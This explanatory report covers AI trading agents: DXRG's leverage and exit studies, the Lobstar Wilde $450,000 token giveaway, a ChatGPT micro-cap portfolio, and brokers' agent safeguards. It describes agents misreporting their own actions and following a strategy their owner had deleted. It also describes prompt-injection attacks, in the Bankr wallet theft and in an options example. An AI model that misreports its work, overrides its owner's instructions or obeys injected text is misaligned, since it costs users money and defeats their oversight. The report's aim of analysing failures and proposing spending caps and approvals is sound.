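The weekly gap is much larger, but most of the agents used the same model and most held long positions, so one bad week could have put many of them behind at once. A better comparison would require choosing human accounts at random before the period began and following all of them for months. No user was ahead when DXRG checked on 12 July. The evidence that the agents lost money is much stronger than the evidence that they did worse than people.

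### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

A careful trader would normally use less leverage on a coin whose price swings more. To test whether the agents did this, DXRG took 6,400 closed positions and measured each coin's volatility at entry as the standard deviation of its hourly returns over the previous 24 hours. It then sorted the positions by volatility into six equal groups.

| Group | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return |
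|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, calmest | 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6, wildest | 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Median leverage was 5 in every volatility group. A typical daily move is about 4.9 (√24) times the typical hourly move, so at leverage of 5, a typical daily swing would be about 7.5% of the money backing a position in the calmest group and 43% in the most volatile. To take the same risk in both, an agent would have had to cut its leverage in the most volatile group to about 0.9. Agents also tended to take slightly larger positions in more volatile coins.

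DXRG calls this the largest single defect in the agents' trading. It made the losses bigger, but it doesn't explain why the trades lost money. In all six groups, the median loss was 0.3 to 0.7 times the coin's typical hourly move, so losses grew largely because prices moved more. Smaller positions in volatile coins would have reduced the losses without making the trades profitable.

The owners' instructions largely determined how much leverage the agents used. Each step up the five-level risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, or 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When an owner specified leverage in the written strategy, the agent usually followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings).

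That second result weakens Barton and colleagues' claim that the harness matters more than anything in the strategy text. Written strategies also often overrode the trading-frequency slider, whereas in DX Terminal Pro the sliders usually limited the text's effect. The owner's choices, whether written or set by slider, seem to have fixed the leverage in advance, and the model did not adjust it to the market.

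### Where the liquidations happened

Liquidations ended 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%) but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of those liquidations, 128 (62%) were of positions using a momentum strategy with the frequency slider at its maximum. A momentum strategy buys what has been rising or shorts what has been falling.

This combination made up about 11% of the positions, or roughly 700. About 18% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the others. To check whether a few bad days had caused the difference, DXRG compared positions within each day, and the odds of liquidation were still about 22 times higher for this combination.

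The 128 liquidations involved 70 agents, so no single reckless agent caused them all. Another 411 positions used momentum strategies at lower frequency settings, and none was liquidated.

Barton and colleagues conclude that people created this risk when they set up the agents. That is plausible, but DXRG didn't assign the settings at random. Someone who wants an agent to chase price moves as often as possible may also ask for high leverage, so lowering only the frequency slider might not have made the agent safe. If a few users owned most of the 70 agents, the result could also reflect their other instructions.

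### The top of the list

The agents' software displayed nine coins in a list of "movers": the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three with the most trading. The agents could trade about 100 markets, so if they had chosen at random, about 9% of their new positions would have been in these coins. The actual share was 46.5%.

This alone doesn't prove that the display influenced the agents, since they might have wanted to trade the biggest gainer anyway. So DXRG compared the third-ranked gainer, which appeared in the list, with the fourth, which didn't. Coins on either side of the cutoff were statistically similar, so a sudden drop in purchases from third to fourth would be due to the display.

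Agents chose the third-ranked gainer 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After allowing for the general decline in purchases from one rank to the next, DXRG estimated that displaying a coin made agents 1.75 times as likely to choose it, with a range of 1.49 to 2.06. This is strong evidence that the harness affected what the agents bought.

The redirected trades explain at most a small part of the $217,000 loss. DXRG estimates that they cost between nothing and $17,000, depending on the assumptions.

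A related, more harmful habit was entering positions after the price had already moved in the direction the agents were betting on. On average, it had moved 1.37% in the previous four hours. Over the next four hours it moved against them by an average of 0.07%, which is small enough to be chance. When agents followed a recent move like this, their picks did slightly worse over the next hour than random picks from the same kind of market.

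### Positions that were up 3% and closed at a loss

According to Barton and colleagues, 43.2% of positions were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of entry. Of those, 49.3% closed at a loss, and only 13.3% kept at least half of their largest gain. DXRG regards this as a failure to take profits.

The 43.2% is less impressive than it looks, because prices that move at random would produce almost the same figure. If σ is a coin's typical hourly move, the chance that a random price rises by 3% at some point in 24 hours is approximately:

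2 × [1 − Φ(3% / (σ × √24))]

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed number is no more than x standard deviations above its average. The result is about 5% for the least volatile group of positions and 73% for the most volatile. The average across all six groups is 42%.

The agents therefore didn't need skill to have so many temporary winners. Some of the missed gains may also have come after the agent had left the trade. The median holding time in the August comparison was only about two hours, and the study doesn't specify whether the 24-hour measurement stopped when a position closed.

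### A fixed stop and target

DXRG then compared the agents' results with what the same positions would have earned if the software had closed them automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The fixed rule would have improved the result by an average of 39 basis points per position, or $19.50 on a $5,000 position.

Most of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. The rule saved an average of 717 basis points on the 205 liquidated positions. Spread over all 6,400 positions, that is:

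205 × 717 / 6,400 = 23 basis points

The other 16 came from ordinary trades. DXRG tested 16 exit rules, and 11 clearly beat the agents' own exits, so the improvement didn't depend on one lucky choice of percentages.

But even the best exit rule lost an average of 9.5 basis points per position. Fees took 11 basis points, half when the position opened and half when it closed. Random trades would lose about that much on average, so even with good exits the agents' choices did about as well as random ones. The uncertainty range for DXRG's estimate runs from a loss of 25.1 basis points to a gain of 8.2.

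An agent that enters at random with a 2% stop and a 4% target will reach the target before the stop one time in three. To cover the fees, it would have to do so 35.2% of the time. A small ability to predict prices would have been enough, but DXRG found no evidence of one.

The gain of 39 basis points may not carry over to other periods. Exit rules don't change the average return before fees when prices move randomly, so the gain suggests that losing positions tended to keep losing during these weeks. This could happen, for example, if the agents were mostly long in a falling market. A tight stop might be less useful when prices recover quickly.

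The rule also depends on working software. During one 48-hour period, a limit on the number of automatic orders left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective stops. Barton and colleagues recommend a single order that opens a position and sets its protection, so that no position can open without it.

### Instructions, information and memory

DXRG also tried to make the agents more careful by telling them in the prompt to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation, but they did so for only 45% of new positions. The agents that stated the distance chose the same position sizes as those that didn't, and 5.8% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.2% for the others.

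The calculation almost certainly didn't cause the extra liquidations. Agents planning aggressive trades were probably more likely to mention it, as Barton and colleagues suggest. More importantly, calculating the danger didn't change the size of the trade. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that instructions can teach a model to mention a constraint without making it follow one. Code that automatically lowered leverage in volatile markets would be more reliable than instructions.

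Extra information didn't measurably help either. In one test, DXRG gave the model 770,000 tokens of context, enough text to fill several books, and its picks did not improve. A separate research agent made 120 recommendations with no detectable value. Following the most successful agents would not have helped, because an agent's rank in one period was almost unrelated to its rank in the next (a correlation of 0.018).

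Agents that saved notes to memory more often tended to make less money (a correlation of −0.20). This could mean that bad notes misled them, or that losing agents had more to write about. In some cases, though, the notes were clearly harmful. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later.

Other agents recorded income from funding payments, which the simulator never made. The software regularly had agents condense their notes, but 40% of the time this made the file longer.

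The most promising prompt change, which encouraged restraint, slightly improved DXRG's internal score, and the agents that intervened least in their positions tended to score best. Barton and colleagues treat these findings as provisional because they had already withdrawn similar claims about prompts.

### Replaying 416 decisions

DXRG also asked whether a better model would have traded better. In June 2026 it took 416 situations that its agents had faced over seven days and gave each one to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. DXRG had used similar replays to test prompts for DX Terminal Pro.

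The models were scored on regret, the gap between the return on a model's choice and the best return it could have achieved. All three averaged 263 to 264 basis points of regret, and the differences were far too small to distinguish from chance.

The models differed much more in cost. The test cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, about 25 times as much. At those rates, the 231,638 rounds of decisions that DXAP agents completed by mid-August would have cost about $4,600 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $113,000 with Claude.

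Claude was more consistent than the two Qwen models. In a separate test, DXRG required the models to trade and repeated each situation three times. Claude changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of situations, while the Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. Consistency didn't improve the results, since all three models' choices ranked close to the middle of the available options, as random choices would.

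This result is useful evidence against paying more for a model to make this kind of decision, but weak evidence that the models are equally good at trading. If short-term price moves are nearly unpredictable, even a much better model would be unlikely to do noticeably better. The test covered only one week and two families of models, and the situations came from a harness that mostly ran Qwen. Frozen situations also can't test how well a model manages a position over several days or recovers from its own mistakes.

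The replay comes from an internal DXRG report that outsiders have not reviewed. DXRG uses the report to argue for training its own model on its trading records, so it has an interest in finding that existing models are interchangeable.

### A 15-minute difference

Barton and colleagues also ran pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In three comparisons, one agent lost $88 while the other made $21, one made $17 while the other lost $38, and one made $9 while the other lost $75. The average gap was $83, entirely because of when the agents checked the market.

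A larger check compared groups of agents that used the same prompt template, and their profits still differed by about $3,500. If the groups had used different prompts, a difference that large could easily have looked like proof that one prompt was better.

DXRG made mistakes of this kind itself and withdrew three claims. The first was that traders could profit from delayed prices in some of Hyperliquid's synthetic markets, but the apparent opportunity came from an error in the timestamps. In each of the other two, DXRG had identified one group of agents as the only profitable one. Neither claim held up when DXRG checked which days the groups had traded on.

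Repeated checking also caused trouble. As new data arrived, DXRG kept recalculating one result's p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance alone. It went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277, so the result was statistically significant by the usual 5% standard on the first and third checks but not the second.

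## Lobstar Wilde and other accounts handed to one agent

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall posted that he had given it a $100 budget and told it to make as much money as possible. GPT-4 could only write text, so he carried out its instructions himself. Other people copied the idea and posted their results under the name HustleGPT.

By 2026 an agent could carry out orders without its owner's help. The best-known example is Lobstar Wilde, which received a wallet with $50,000 that February. Within three days it had given a stranger memecoins quoted at several hundred thousand dollars.

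### Fifty thousand dollars and no limits

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes OpenClaw as open-source software that runs an agent on the owner's computer and lets it act without waiting for a prompt.

Pash announced the agent on X on 20 February, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. In his post, quoted by HODLFM, he said he had put "50 grand worth of sol" in the wallet and "Told him make no mistakes." He also planned to give the agent an X account to document its path to becoming a millionaire. News reports described the goal as turning $50,000 into $1 million.

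In his post-mortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) says he instead told the agent to be itself and have fun. This fits its behaviour much better, since an agent trying to reach $1 million would have little reason to give money to strangers.

The agent had the Solana wallet, access to trading protocols, an X account, and keys to services for web search, book downloads and image analysis. It could also edit the file that defined its personality. Pash had kept an earlier version away from money and other people for weeks, but found it boring. SolanaFloor reports that he advised developers to shape an agent's personality and desires instead of telling it what not to do.

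The agent could therefore choose and send a payment without anyone's approval. Pash could shut it down, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

### Money from a coin it didn't create

Strangers soon launched a memecoin called LOBSTAR. According to Pash, they did so without being asked, gave the agent 5% of the supply and sent the coin's trading fees to its wallet, so the agent earned money on every trade.

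Lobstar Wilde spent much of its time reading philosophy and posting about what it read. After reading Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, a book about squandering excess wealth, it began giving money to people who begged in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to the beggar and write a mocking post about the gift.

Pash called this a self-sustaining machine because the posts attracted traders whose fees went back into the wallet. If the wallet received, say, 1% of each trade, a $300 gift would pay for itself only after attracting $30,000 of extra trading.

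The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar Wilde agent accumulates $1.1M in wallet, heavily invested in Lobstar token* (2026) reported that the wallet's paper value reached $1.1 million within 24 hours, including $661,000 in LOBSTAR. The article is a short item on a minor site, so the total may be unreliable. Even if it is right, most of the money came from a gift.

### A crash, then a mistaken balance

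Pash's post-mortem describes how the agent came to send all its LOBSTAR on 22 February:

1. The agent tried to use a tool whose name was longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider rejected the request, and because the faulty entry stayed in the conversation, it rejected every later request too. The agent was inactive for more than six hours.
2. OpenClaw normally summarises a long conversation before it becomes too big, and first prompts the agent to save anything important to a file. Both steps need a working model call, so neither was possible.
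3. Pash started a new session. The agent still had its personality file, notes and tools, but the old conversation was no longer in its context. It had never written down that it owned about 52 million LOBSTAR.
4. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old conversations. It learned that it had been buying tokens and sending them to beggars, but not how many tokens it already had.
5. A user called Treasure David asked for 4 SOL, then worth about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR to send him.
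6. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw about 52.4 million tokens and assumed that it had just bought them all. It sent him everything.

Pash wrote that he lost $450,000 because of a 200-character limit. This gives the crash too much of the blame. The agent did not need to remember its earlier balance, because the wallet's holdings were on a public ledger and it could have looked them up before buying. The number of tokens it bought was:

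balance after the purchase − balance before it

With invented but realistic figures, 52,439,000 − 52,389,000 gives 50,000 tokens. The agent skipped the subtraction and treated the first number as the answer.

A rough check of the price would also have exposed the error. If $320 bought 52.4 million tokens, or about 5.2% of the supply, the entire coin would have been worth about $6,100, but its market value was in the millions.

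Some reports blame a misplaced decimal point instead. Cryptoast's French report *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* says the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 52.439 million. MEXC's reposted article *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) also describes a decimal error.

Pash's explanation is more convincing because the agent sent its whole balance. An amount mistakenly multiplied by 1,000 would have matched its holdings only by coincidence. Somebody seems to have worked backwards from the transfer to get the figure of 52,439. It is still about the right size, since $300 would have bought between 36,000 and 63,000 tokens at the prices implied by the reported values of the gift.

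### What the beggar's message did

Treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus "because of a lobster like you" and needed 4 SOL for treatment. MEXC's *Solana AI agent loses $441K worth of meme tokens in donation error* (2026) says the post convinced the agent to send funds. The post did persuade the agent to give him something, but it did not ask for 52 million tokens or contain hidden instructions. Pash first suspected prompt injection but later ruled it out.

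The agent doesn't seem to have acted out of sympathy either. According to ForkLog, the agent posted "If he dies tomorrow, I will laugh" when it made the transfer. It had sent similar gifts before, and a message from another beggar could have led to the same loss that morning.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, says the agent misinterpreted the request. According to Pash, however, the agent understood the request well enough to buy roughly the right amount and made its mistake afterwards. A filter for malicious messages would therefore probably not have prevented the mistake.

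The agent's explanation was unreliable. It posted that it had tried to send the beggar four dollars, but the beggar had asked for 4 SOL, worth about 80 times as much.

Some people suspected that Pash had staged the transfer to promote the coin. Publicity could benefit him or the agent's wallet, because more trading meant more fees. TokenPost reports that the recipient moved his proceeds to an address that already held significant funds, which added to the suspicion. But this is weak evidence, because people often use several wallets. Outsiders can confirm the transfer on the blockchain, but they have to rely on Pash's account of the crash and the model's error about its balance.

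### Worth $441,000, sold for $40,000

The agent valued its gift at "a quarter million dollars". Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, puts it at roughly $450,000. TokenPost gives $441,788, and SolanaFloor says the tokens were worth about $441,000 at the time of the transfer. But Cryptoast says they were worth $250,000 then and passed $440,000 only after the price rose. The figures may differ because people checked the price at different minutes.

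Treasure David sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 16% of the lower valuation and 9% of the higher one. The pool formula from the earlier memecoin example explains why he got so little. If a pool contains money worth x and someone sells tokens with a quoted value of V, the payout before fees is:

x × V / (x + V)

A payout of $40,000 implies that the pool held about $48,000 if V was $250,000, or about $44,000 if V was $441,788. This is only an estimate, because the real trades may have gone through several pools and other people were trading at the same time. Still, on either valuation, buyers had put up far less money than the quoted value of the gift.

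The recipient may have kept even less. According to the article on MEXC that blames a decimal error, he was left with about $6,000 after putting much of his money into a new token named after him, which quickly collapsed.

For the same reason, Pash's agent did not lose $450,000 in cash. It gave away tokens that it had received for free and could probably have sold for only about $40,000 itself. Of the $50,000 from Pash, the agent had spent only roughly $300 on LOBSTAR for the gift.

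### The agent and the coin afterwards

LOBSTAR fell 80% after the transfer and then rose 488%, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar token price recovers 488% after 52M token mishap* (2026). That left the price about 18% higher than before the fall. Within 24 hours the coin had reached a market value of about $13 million, with $42 million of trading.

Pash told the agent about the error, and it replied that it had never laughed so hard. It spent the rest of the day setting tasks for strangers. It paid $500 each to a man who sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, a woman who questioned a stranger on a beach in Málaga, and a man who climbed a mountain in Utah. It also disqualified three people for submitting fake evidence.

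Pash says the agent's wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of that day, $250,000 more than he had put in. The increase is about 0.6% of the $42 million of trading, so fees could plausibly explain all of it. The post-mortem describes no trade that the agent made for profit. The agent's income came from other people's trading in a coin that strangers had tied to its wallet.

Trust Wallet's *Lobstar* (2026) gives the token's market value as $1.46 million on 17 May, 89% below the February figure of $13 million. At that price, the tokens that Treasure David sold for $40,000 would have had a quoted value of about $77,000, though selling them all at once would again have brought in much less.

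### A cap on each transfer

Lobstar Wilde's gifts were usually worth a few hundred dollars, and its largest routine payments were the $500 rewards. A $500 cap per transfer would have allowed all of these and blocked the mistaken transfer, which was at least 500 times too large.

The cap would have worked even though the agent was wrong about its balance. The software would only need to multiply the number of tokens by their price and reject any payment over $500. For a coin without a reliable price, the owner could limit each transfer to, say, 1% of the holding.

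Edge and Node's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*, a blog post by a company in the industry, recommends transfer limits, human approval for large payments, and records that survive a crash. Human approval would also have worked if Pash had looked at the amount. Saved records are less certain to help, because this agent read its old conversations and still missed the existing tokens.

An agent can make many small payments, so a daily limit is useful too. The agent also must not be able to change the limits. OpenClaw agents can run programs and edit files, so one with access to the private key might get around a rule stored on the same computer. A smart contract that holds the money and enforces the limits would be safer. The instruction "Make no mistakes" doesn't limit spending, because it depends on the agent recognising its mistakes.

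Brokers that now allow customers' agents offer some of these limits, but Finder found that their terms leave customers to cover any losses from an agent's errors.

### Owockibot gives away its key

Another agent, Owockibot, published its own wallet's private key in February 2026 and lost about $2,100. Unlike Lobstar Wilde's single bad payment, this mistake let anyone who saw the key make payments from the wallet without the agent.

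A cap in the agent's own software would therefore not have stopped a thief, though a cap in a smart contract could have slowed one down. Keeping the key out of the model's reach, as ElizaOS does, would have been simpler. Owockibot's small balance also limited the loss. The same mistake could have cost over twenty times as much if the wallet had held Lobstar Wilde's $50,000.

### ChatGPT and $100 of tiny companies

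Both crypto agents became known for a mistake. Nathan Smith's experiment with ChatGPT is more useful for judging investment results, because he fixed its length in advance and published the outcome even though it was poor.

Smith, a teenager, started in June 2025 with $100 of real money. According to Switzer's *Someone let AI fully-control their stock portfolio*, ChatGPT could buy only whole shares of US-listed micro-caps, companies worth less than $300 million. The test would last six months.

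Smith reported his progress in a weekly series on HackerNoon, *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?* He gave ChatGPT closing prices after each trading day. Once a week, it reconsidered the whole portfolio using Deep Research, a mode that searches the web and writes a long report. ChatGPT chose the stocks, and a program enforced its stop-losses. Smith decided what data it received and presumably placed the orders, much as Fall had done for GPT-4.

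In the final instalment of nathanbsmith729's *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?* (2026), the account held the following:

| Holding | Cost | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 shares of MIST | $24.50 | $29.12 |
| 5 shares of SLS | $7.05 | $14.35 |
| 20 shares of JSPR | $37.60 | $35.20 |
| Cash | | $4.21 |
| Total | | $82.88 |

ChatGPT lost about 17%, while the same $100 in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would have grown to $111.68. The three remaining stocks were together worth $9.52 more than their purchase price, so the ones it had already sold must have lost about $26.64 in total.

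On 6 November the account was worth half its earlier peak. By Thanksgiving, three weeks later, it had recovered to 11% below its starting value, but it fell again before the end. The account could hold only a few stocks because it had so little money and was not allowed to buy fractional shares. JSPR made up 42% of the final balance.

The loss is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT is bad at picking stocks. Smith reports an annualised Sharpe ratio of −0.24. Over half a year, the formula used earlier for Alpha Arena gives:

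t = −0.24 × √0.5 = −0.17

The result is so close to zero that luck could easily explain it. The S&P 500 is also an imperfect benchmark, because its movements explained only 2.7% of the variation in the account's daily returns. An index of very small companies would be a fairer test.

Smith's record is unusually open. He publishes the trade log, the conversations and a 40-page evaluation in a public repository, *LLM Trading Lab*, under the username LuckyOne7777. He says he leaves past results unchanged. In August 2025, after readers criticised his methods, he admitted that the methods had been "pretty sloppy and untrustworthy".

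Smith biased the experiment early on by dropping DeepSeek, one of the two models he started with, after it lost about 20% in its first week. He wrote that six more months would be a humiliation.

Keeping only the better of two accounts biases the result upward. If neither model has any skill, the better one will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean after the first week, or 5.6 percentage points with a typical weekly swing of 10%. ChatGPT lost money anyway, so the bias didn't create a false success here. But if it had finished with a 5% gain, readers could have credited ChatGPT for a return that came from dropping DeepSeek.

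### Agents that must pay their own way

Some developers want agents to earn enough to cover their own running costs. A 2026 Cryptoast headline was about an agent said to "finance its own existence" through x402, a system that lets programs pay for online services in crypto. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin was wary of the idea, according to the same headline.

Covering costs is quite hard for a small trading account. In DXRG's replay test, one decision cost about 2 cents with Qwen3.7-Plus and 49 cents with Claude Fable 5. At those rates, an agent that made one decision an hour would cost about $174 a year with Qwen3.7-Plus or $4,290 with Claude Fable 5. A $1,000 account would need an annual return of 17% or 429% just to pay for the model, before any trading losses.

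A larger account needs a smaller percentage return to cover its costs, because the model's bill doesn't grow with the balance. With $50,000, the same costs come to 0.35% or 8.6% a year. An owner could therefore make an agent nominally self-funding by giving it enough money at the start for the interest to cover its costs.

Donations also make it hard to tell whether an agent supports itself by trading. Lobstar Wilde's fee income could have paid for many model calls, but an agent without a famous coin couldn't earn the same. To show that an agent lives off its trades, its owner would have to publish the wallet address at the start, list every deposit and gift separately, and include the model and server bills. A public wallet shows the first two fairly well, but it misses any bill the owner pays by credit card.

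### Why success stories are so common

People whose agents made money have more reason to post about them, so most of the stories can be about winners even if most agents lose.

In DX Terminal Pro, 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Suppose that 1,000 people each run an agent with the same chance of success, and that half of the winners post about it but only 5% of the losers do. There would be 81 success stories and about 42 stories of losses:

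81 / (81 + 42) = 66%

About two thirds of the posts would report a profit, even though five out of six agents had lost money. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many people didn't post.

Owners can also choose when to post. An account whose value moves at random is roughly twice as likely to be up 20% at some point during a month as at the end of it. An owner who posts a screenshot on the best day can report a gain that is gone a week later. Smith's fixed six-month term prevented this. Pash's post-mortem gave the wallet's balance just after its most famous day.

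Stories about an agent's success can help it make money if it has its own coin. Lobstar Wilde's wallet grew because its mistake went viral and people traded LOBSTAR, which generated fees. Someone else could run the same software with the same $50,000 and earn no fees because nobody had heard of their agent.

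## Brokers and exchanges that let customers' agents trade

In 2026 several US brokers and the crypto exchange Coinbase began letting customers' AI agents place orders in their investment accounts. The brokerage app Public started on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May, Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. Webull started its service in April but didn't announce it until two months later, Finder reports.

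An agent trading through one of these companies never holds a private key, so it can't publish one as Owockibot did. It can still make a bad trade, and under every company's terms the customer bears the loss.

### Who picks the trades

At Robinhood, Coinbase and Webull, a customer can connect an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and let it decide what to buy. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model call functions in other companies' software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the functions available in June, including ones that return share prices, simulate orders and place them.

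Public and SoFi use AI mainly to set up rules. A Public customer types instructions in ordinary language, and the software turns them into confirmation screens for the customer to approve. It then carries out the instructions on a schedule or whenever the stated conditions occur. In SoFi's Composer, customers also set the rules beforehand and can test them on past prices.

With fixed rules, the customer can spot a misunderstanding before any money moves, but an error they miss on the confirmation screen will recur every time the rule runs. A model that chooses its own trades can make a new mistake each time, and the customer has no rule to check beforehand.

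Trading by an agent can overlap with trading by fixed rules. Robinhood, for example, suggests telling an agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day. The model has to keep applying that rule correctly, which an ordinary script would probably do more reliably.

### Limits, approvals and ways to stop

The three main products differ most in how much of the customer's money the agent can reach.

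| | Robinhood, with an outside agent | Coinbase | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent trades | A dedicated account | A separate portfolio or the main account | The customer's brokerage and crypto accounts |
| Limit on spending | The money in that account | Optional caps per order and per 24 hours | The approved instructions |
| Approval | Optional for each trade | Varies with the agent's app | Once, before the rules start |
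| Notice of trades | Push notification and live feed | Coinbase's guide describes none | No advance alert, but a log of every action |
| How to stop it | Disconnect it in the app | Revoke access, or set a cap of zero | Pause, edit or end the rules |

Robinhood (2026) announced a spending limit on its separate credit card for agents but no comparable cap on trades, so the customer's main protection is the size of the deposit. Although the agent can spend only that deposit, it can read the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. It can also trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to.

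Robinhood promises that its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. It doesn't explain how staff would see the customer's conversation with the agent in another company's app. Its terms state that Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and that the customer assumes all risk.

In September Robinhood added agents that run inside its own app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*. Trade approvals for these agents are on by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, an earlier agreement for employees testing the product, suggests what could happen if approvals are turned off. Under that agreement, an automated task could run every minute, or about 390 times in a normal trading day, and place trades each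 time. Pausing the agent would not cancel orders it had already submitted. The terms for customers may differ.

Coinbase only promised spending caps at launch, but its current guide explains how to set them. Coinbase enforces the caps on its own servers, so neither the prompt nor the agent can change them. A limit of this kind would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer.

An account has no caps until the customer sets them, and they don't apply when an agent closes a position or converts one currency to another. A separate portfolio can hold only spot crypto, meaning coins bought outright. To let an agent trade US futures, which are riskier, a customer must give it access to the default portfolio, which is less isolated.

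A customer's agent can't withdraw money from Coinbase, except to pay approved data providers up to $5 at a time in USDC, a digital dollar. But Coinbase doesn't ensure that anyone confirms a trade. In Coinbase's tests, Claude's web app asked the user before placing an order, while ChatGPT placed it straight away. Less capable models sometimes ordered the wrong product.

Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure* says that active rules can transfer money as well as trade, and that nobody can reverse a completed transaction. Customers bear the loss if a rule relies on faulty news or market data from another company.

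Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account. Webull shows a preview before each order and lets customers cap an order's size and value.

### When $200 becomes 200 shares

An invented example shows how much these limits matter. A customer has $20,000 with one of the companies and wants an agent to manage $2,000 of it. She tells the agent to buy $200 of an asset priced at $50 a unit, but it misreads this as 200 units, which would cost $10,000. By the time she notices and sells, the price has fallen 30%.

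| Arrangement | Mistaken purchases on the first day | Loss after a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, $2,000 deposit, no approvals | $2,000 | $600 |
| Coinbase, $2,000 separate portfolio, caps of $250 an order and $500 a day | $500 | $150 |
| Coinbase, main account, no caps | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Public, error missed on the confirmation screen | $10,000 | $3,000 |

The Robinhood figure assumes that the agent spends everything it has because it can't afford 200 units. At Coinbase, the capped agent would get an error showing how much of its limit was left, so it could split the purchase into two $250 orders. It could then spend its $500 daily limit again each day and use up the whole $2,000 by the fourth day. The separate portfolio would keep it from losing more than that.

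At Public, a weekly rule would buy another 200 units the following week.

Approval would prevent the whole loss if the customer read the order properly. A quick notification would also help a lot, because selling a large company's shares a few minutes after buying them usually costs little.

These figures assume that the agent buys with cash. Options, futures and borrowed money can cost a customer more than the original deposit.

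### Why insurance doesn't pay for a bad trade

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects customers of a US brokerage firm if the firm fails and customers' assets are missing. According to Finder, it covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, but does not cover losses from a fall in an investment's value or from bad advice.

In the Robinhood example, no assets are missing. The customer has 40 shares she didn't want, worth $1,400 instead of $2,000. If the broker then failed and the shares disappeared, SIPC could cover the missing shares but not the earlier $600 loss. An insurer that refunded unintended trades would also have to decide what each customer had intended, and anyone with a losing trade would have a reason to blame the agent.

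Crypto has even less protection. Public warns in its app listing that neither SIPC nor the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, protects customers' crypto holdings.

### The theft from Bankr's users

Bankr is a crypto trading assistant that creates wallets for its users and carries out transactions they request in ordinary language. In May 2026 an attacker got into at least 14 of those wallets. Some users reported losses of up to $150,000 each, according to MEXC's *Bankr Freezes Transfers After 14 Wallets Compromised* (2026).

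ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Bankr Wallets Compromised in Social Engineering Attack, $440,000 Stolen* attributes the theft to manipulated prompts that exploited the trust between Bankr's bot and Grok and led to unauthorised transactions. ThreatCluster collects other outlets' reports, so its $440,000 figure and its explanation are fairly uncertain. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* also mentions prompt injection as part of the method.

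Bankr suspended swaps, transfers and token launches. It told affected users to abandon their wallets and promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds". MEXC's article gives no timeline for the payments, and none of these reports confirms that Bankr made them. The promise is more generous than the brokers' terms, which give customers no right to a refund for an agent's mistake.

The same attack would be harder to profit from at Coinbase, where the agent can't send money to a stranger. An attacker would have to profit indirectly, for example by getting the agent to overpay for something the attacker was selling.

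### Options agents and their missing safeguards

Options make a manipulated trade much more dangerous. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell an asset, usually 100 shares, at a fixed price (the strike) until a set date. The buyer can lose only the price of the option, but the seller can lose far more. Someone who sells a call (a right to buy) without owning the shares can lose an unlimited amount, because a share price can rise indefinitely.

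Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, examined how well agents prevent such losses. They give the example of an agent that sells a put, a right to sell, at a strike of $100 and buys another at $95 for protection. It receives $1 a share overall. If the shares collapse, it must buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95, so it loses at most:

($100 − $95 − $1) × 100 = $400

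Without the protective second put, the agent could lose just under $9,900 if the shares became worthless. An attacker could publish a comment calling that put a drag on returns. An agent that believed the comment and left out the put would still be betting in the same direction, but with about 25 times as much at risk. A spending cap might not catch the change, because selling an option brings money in.

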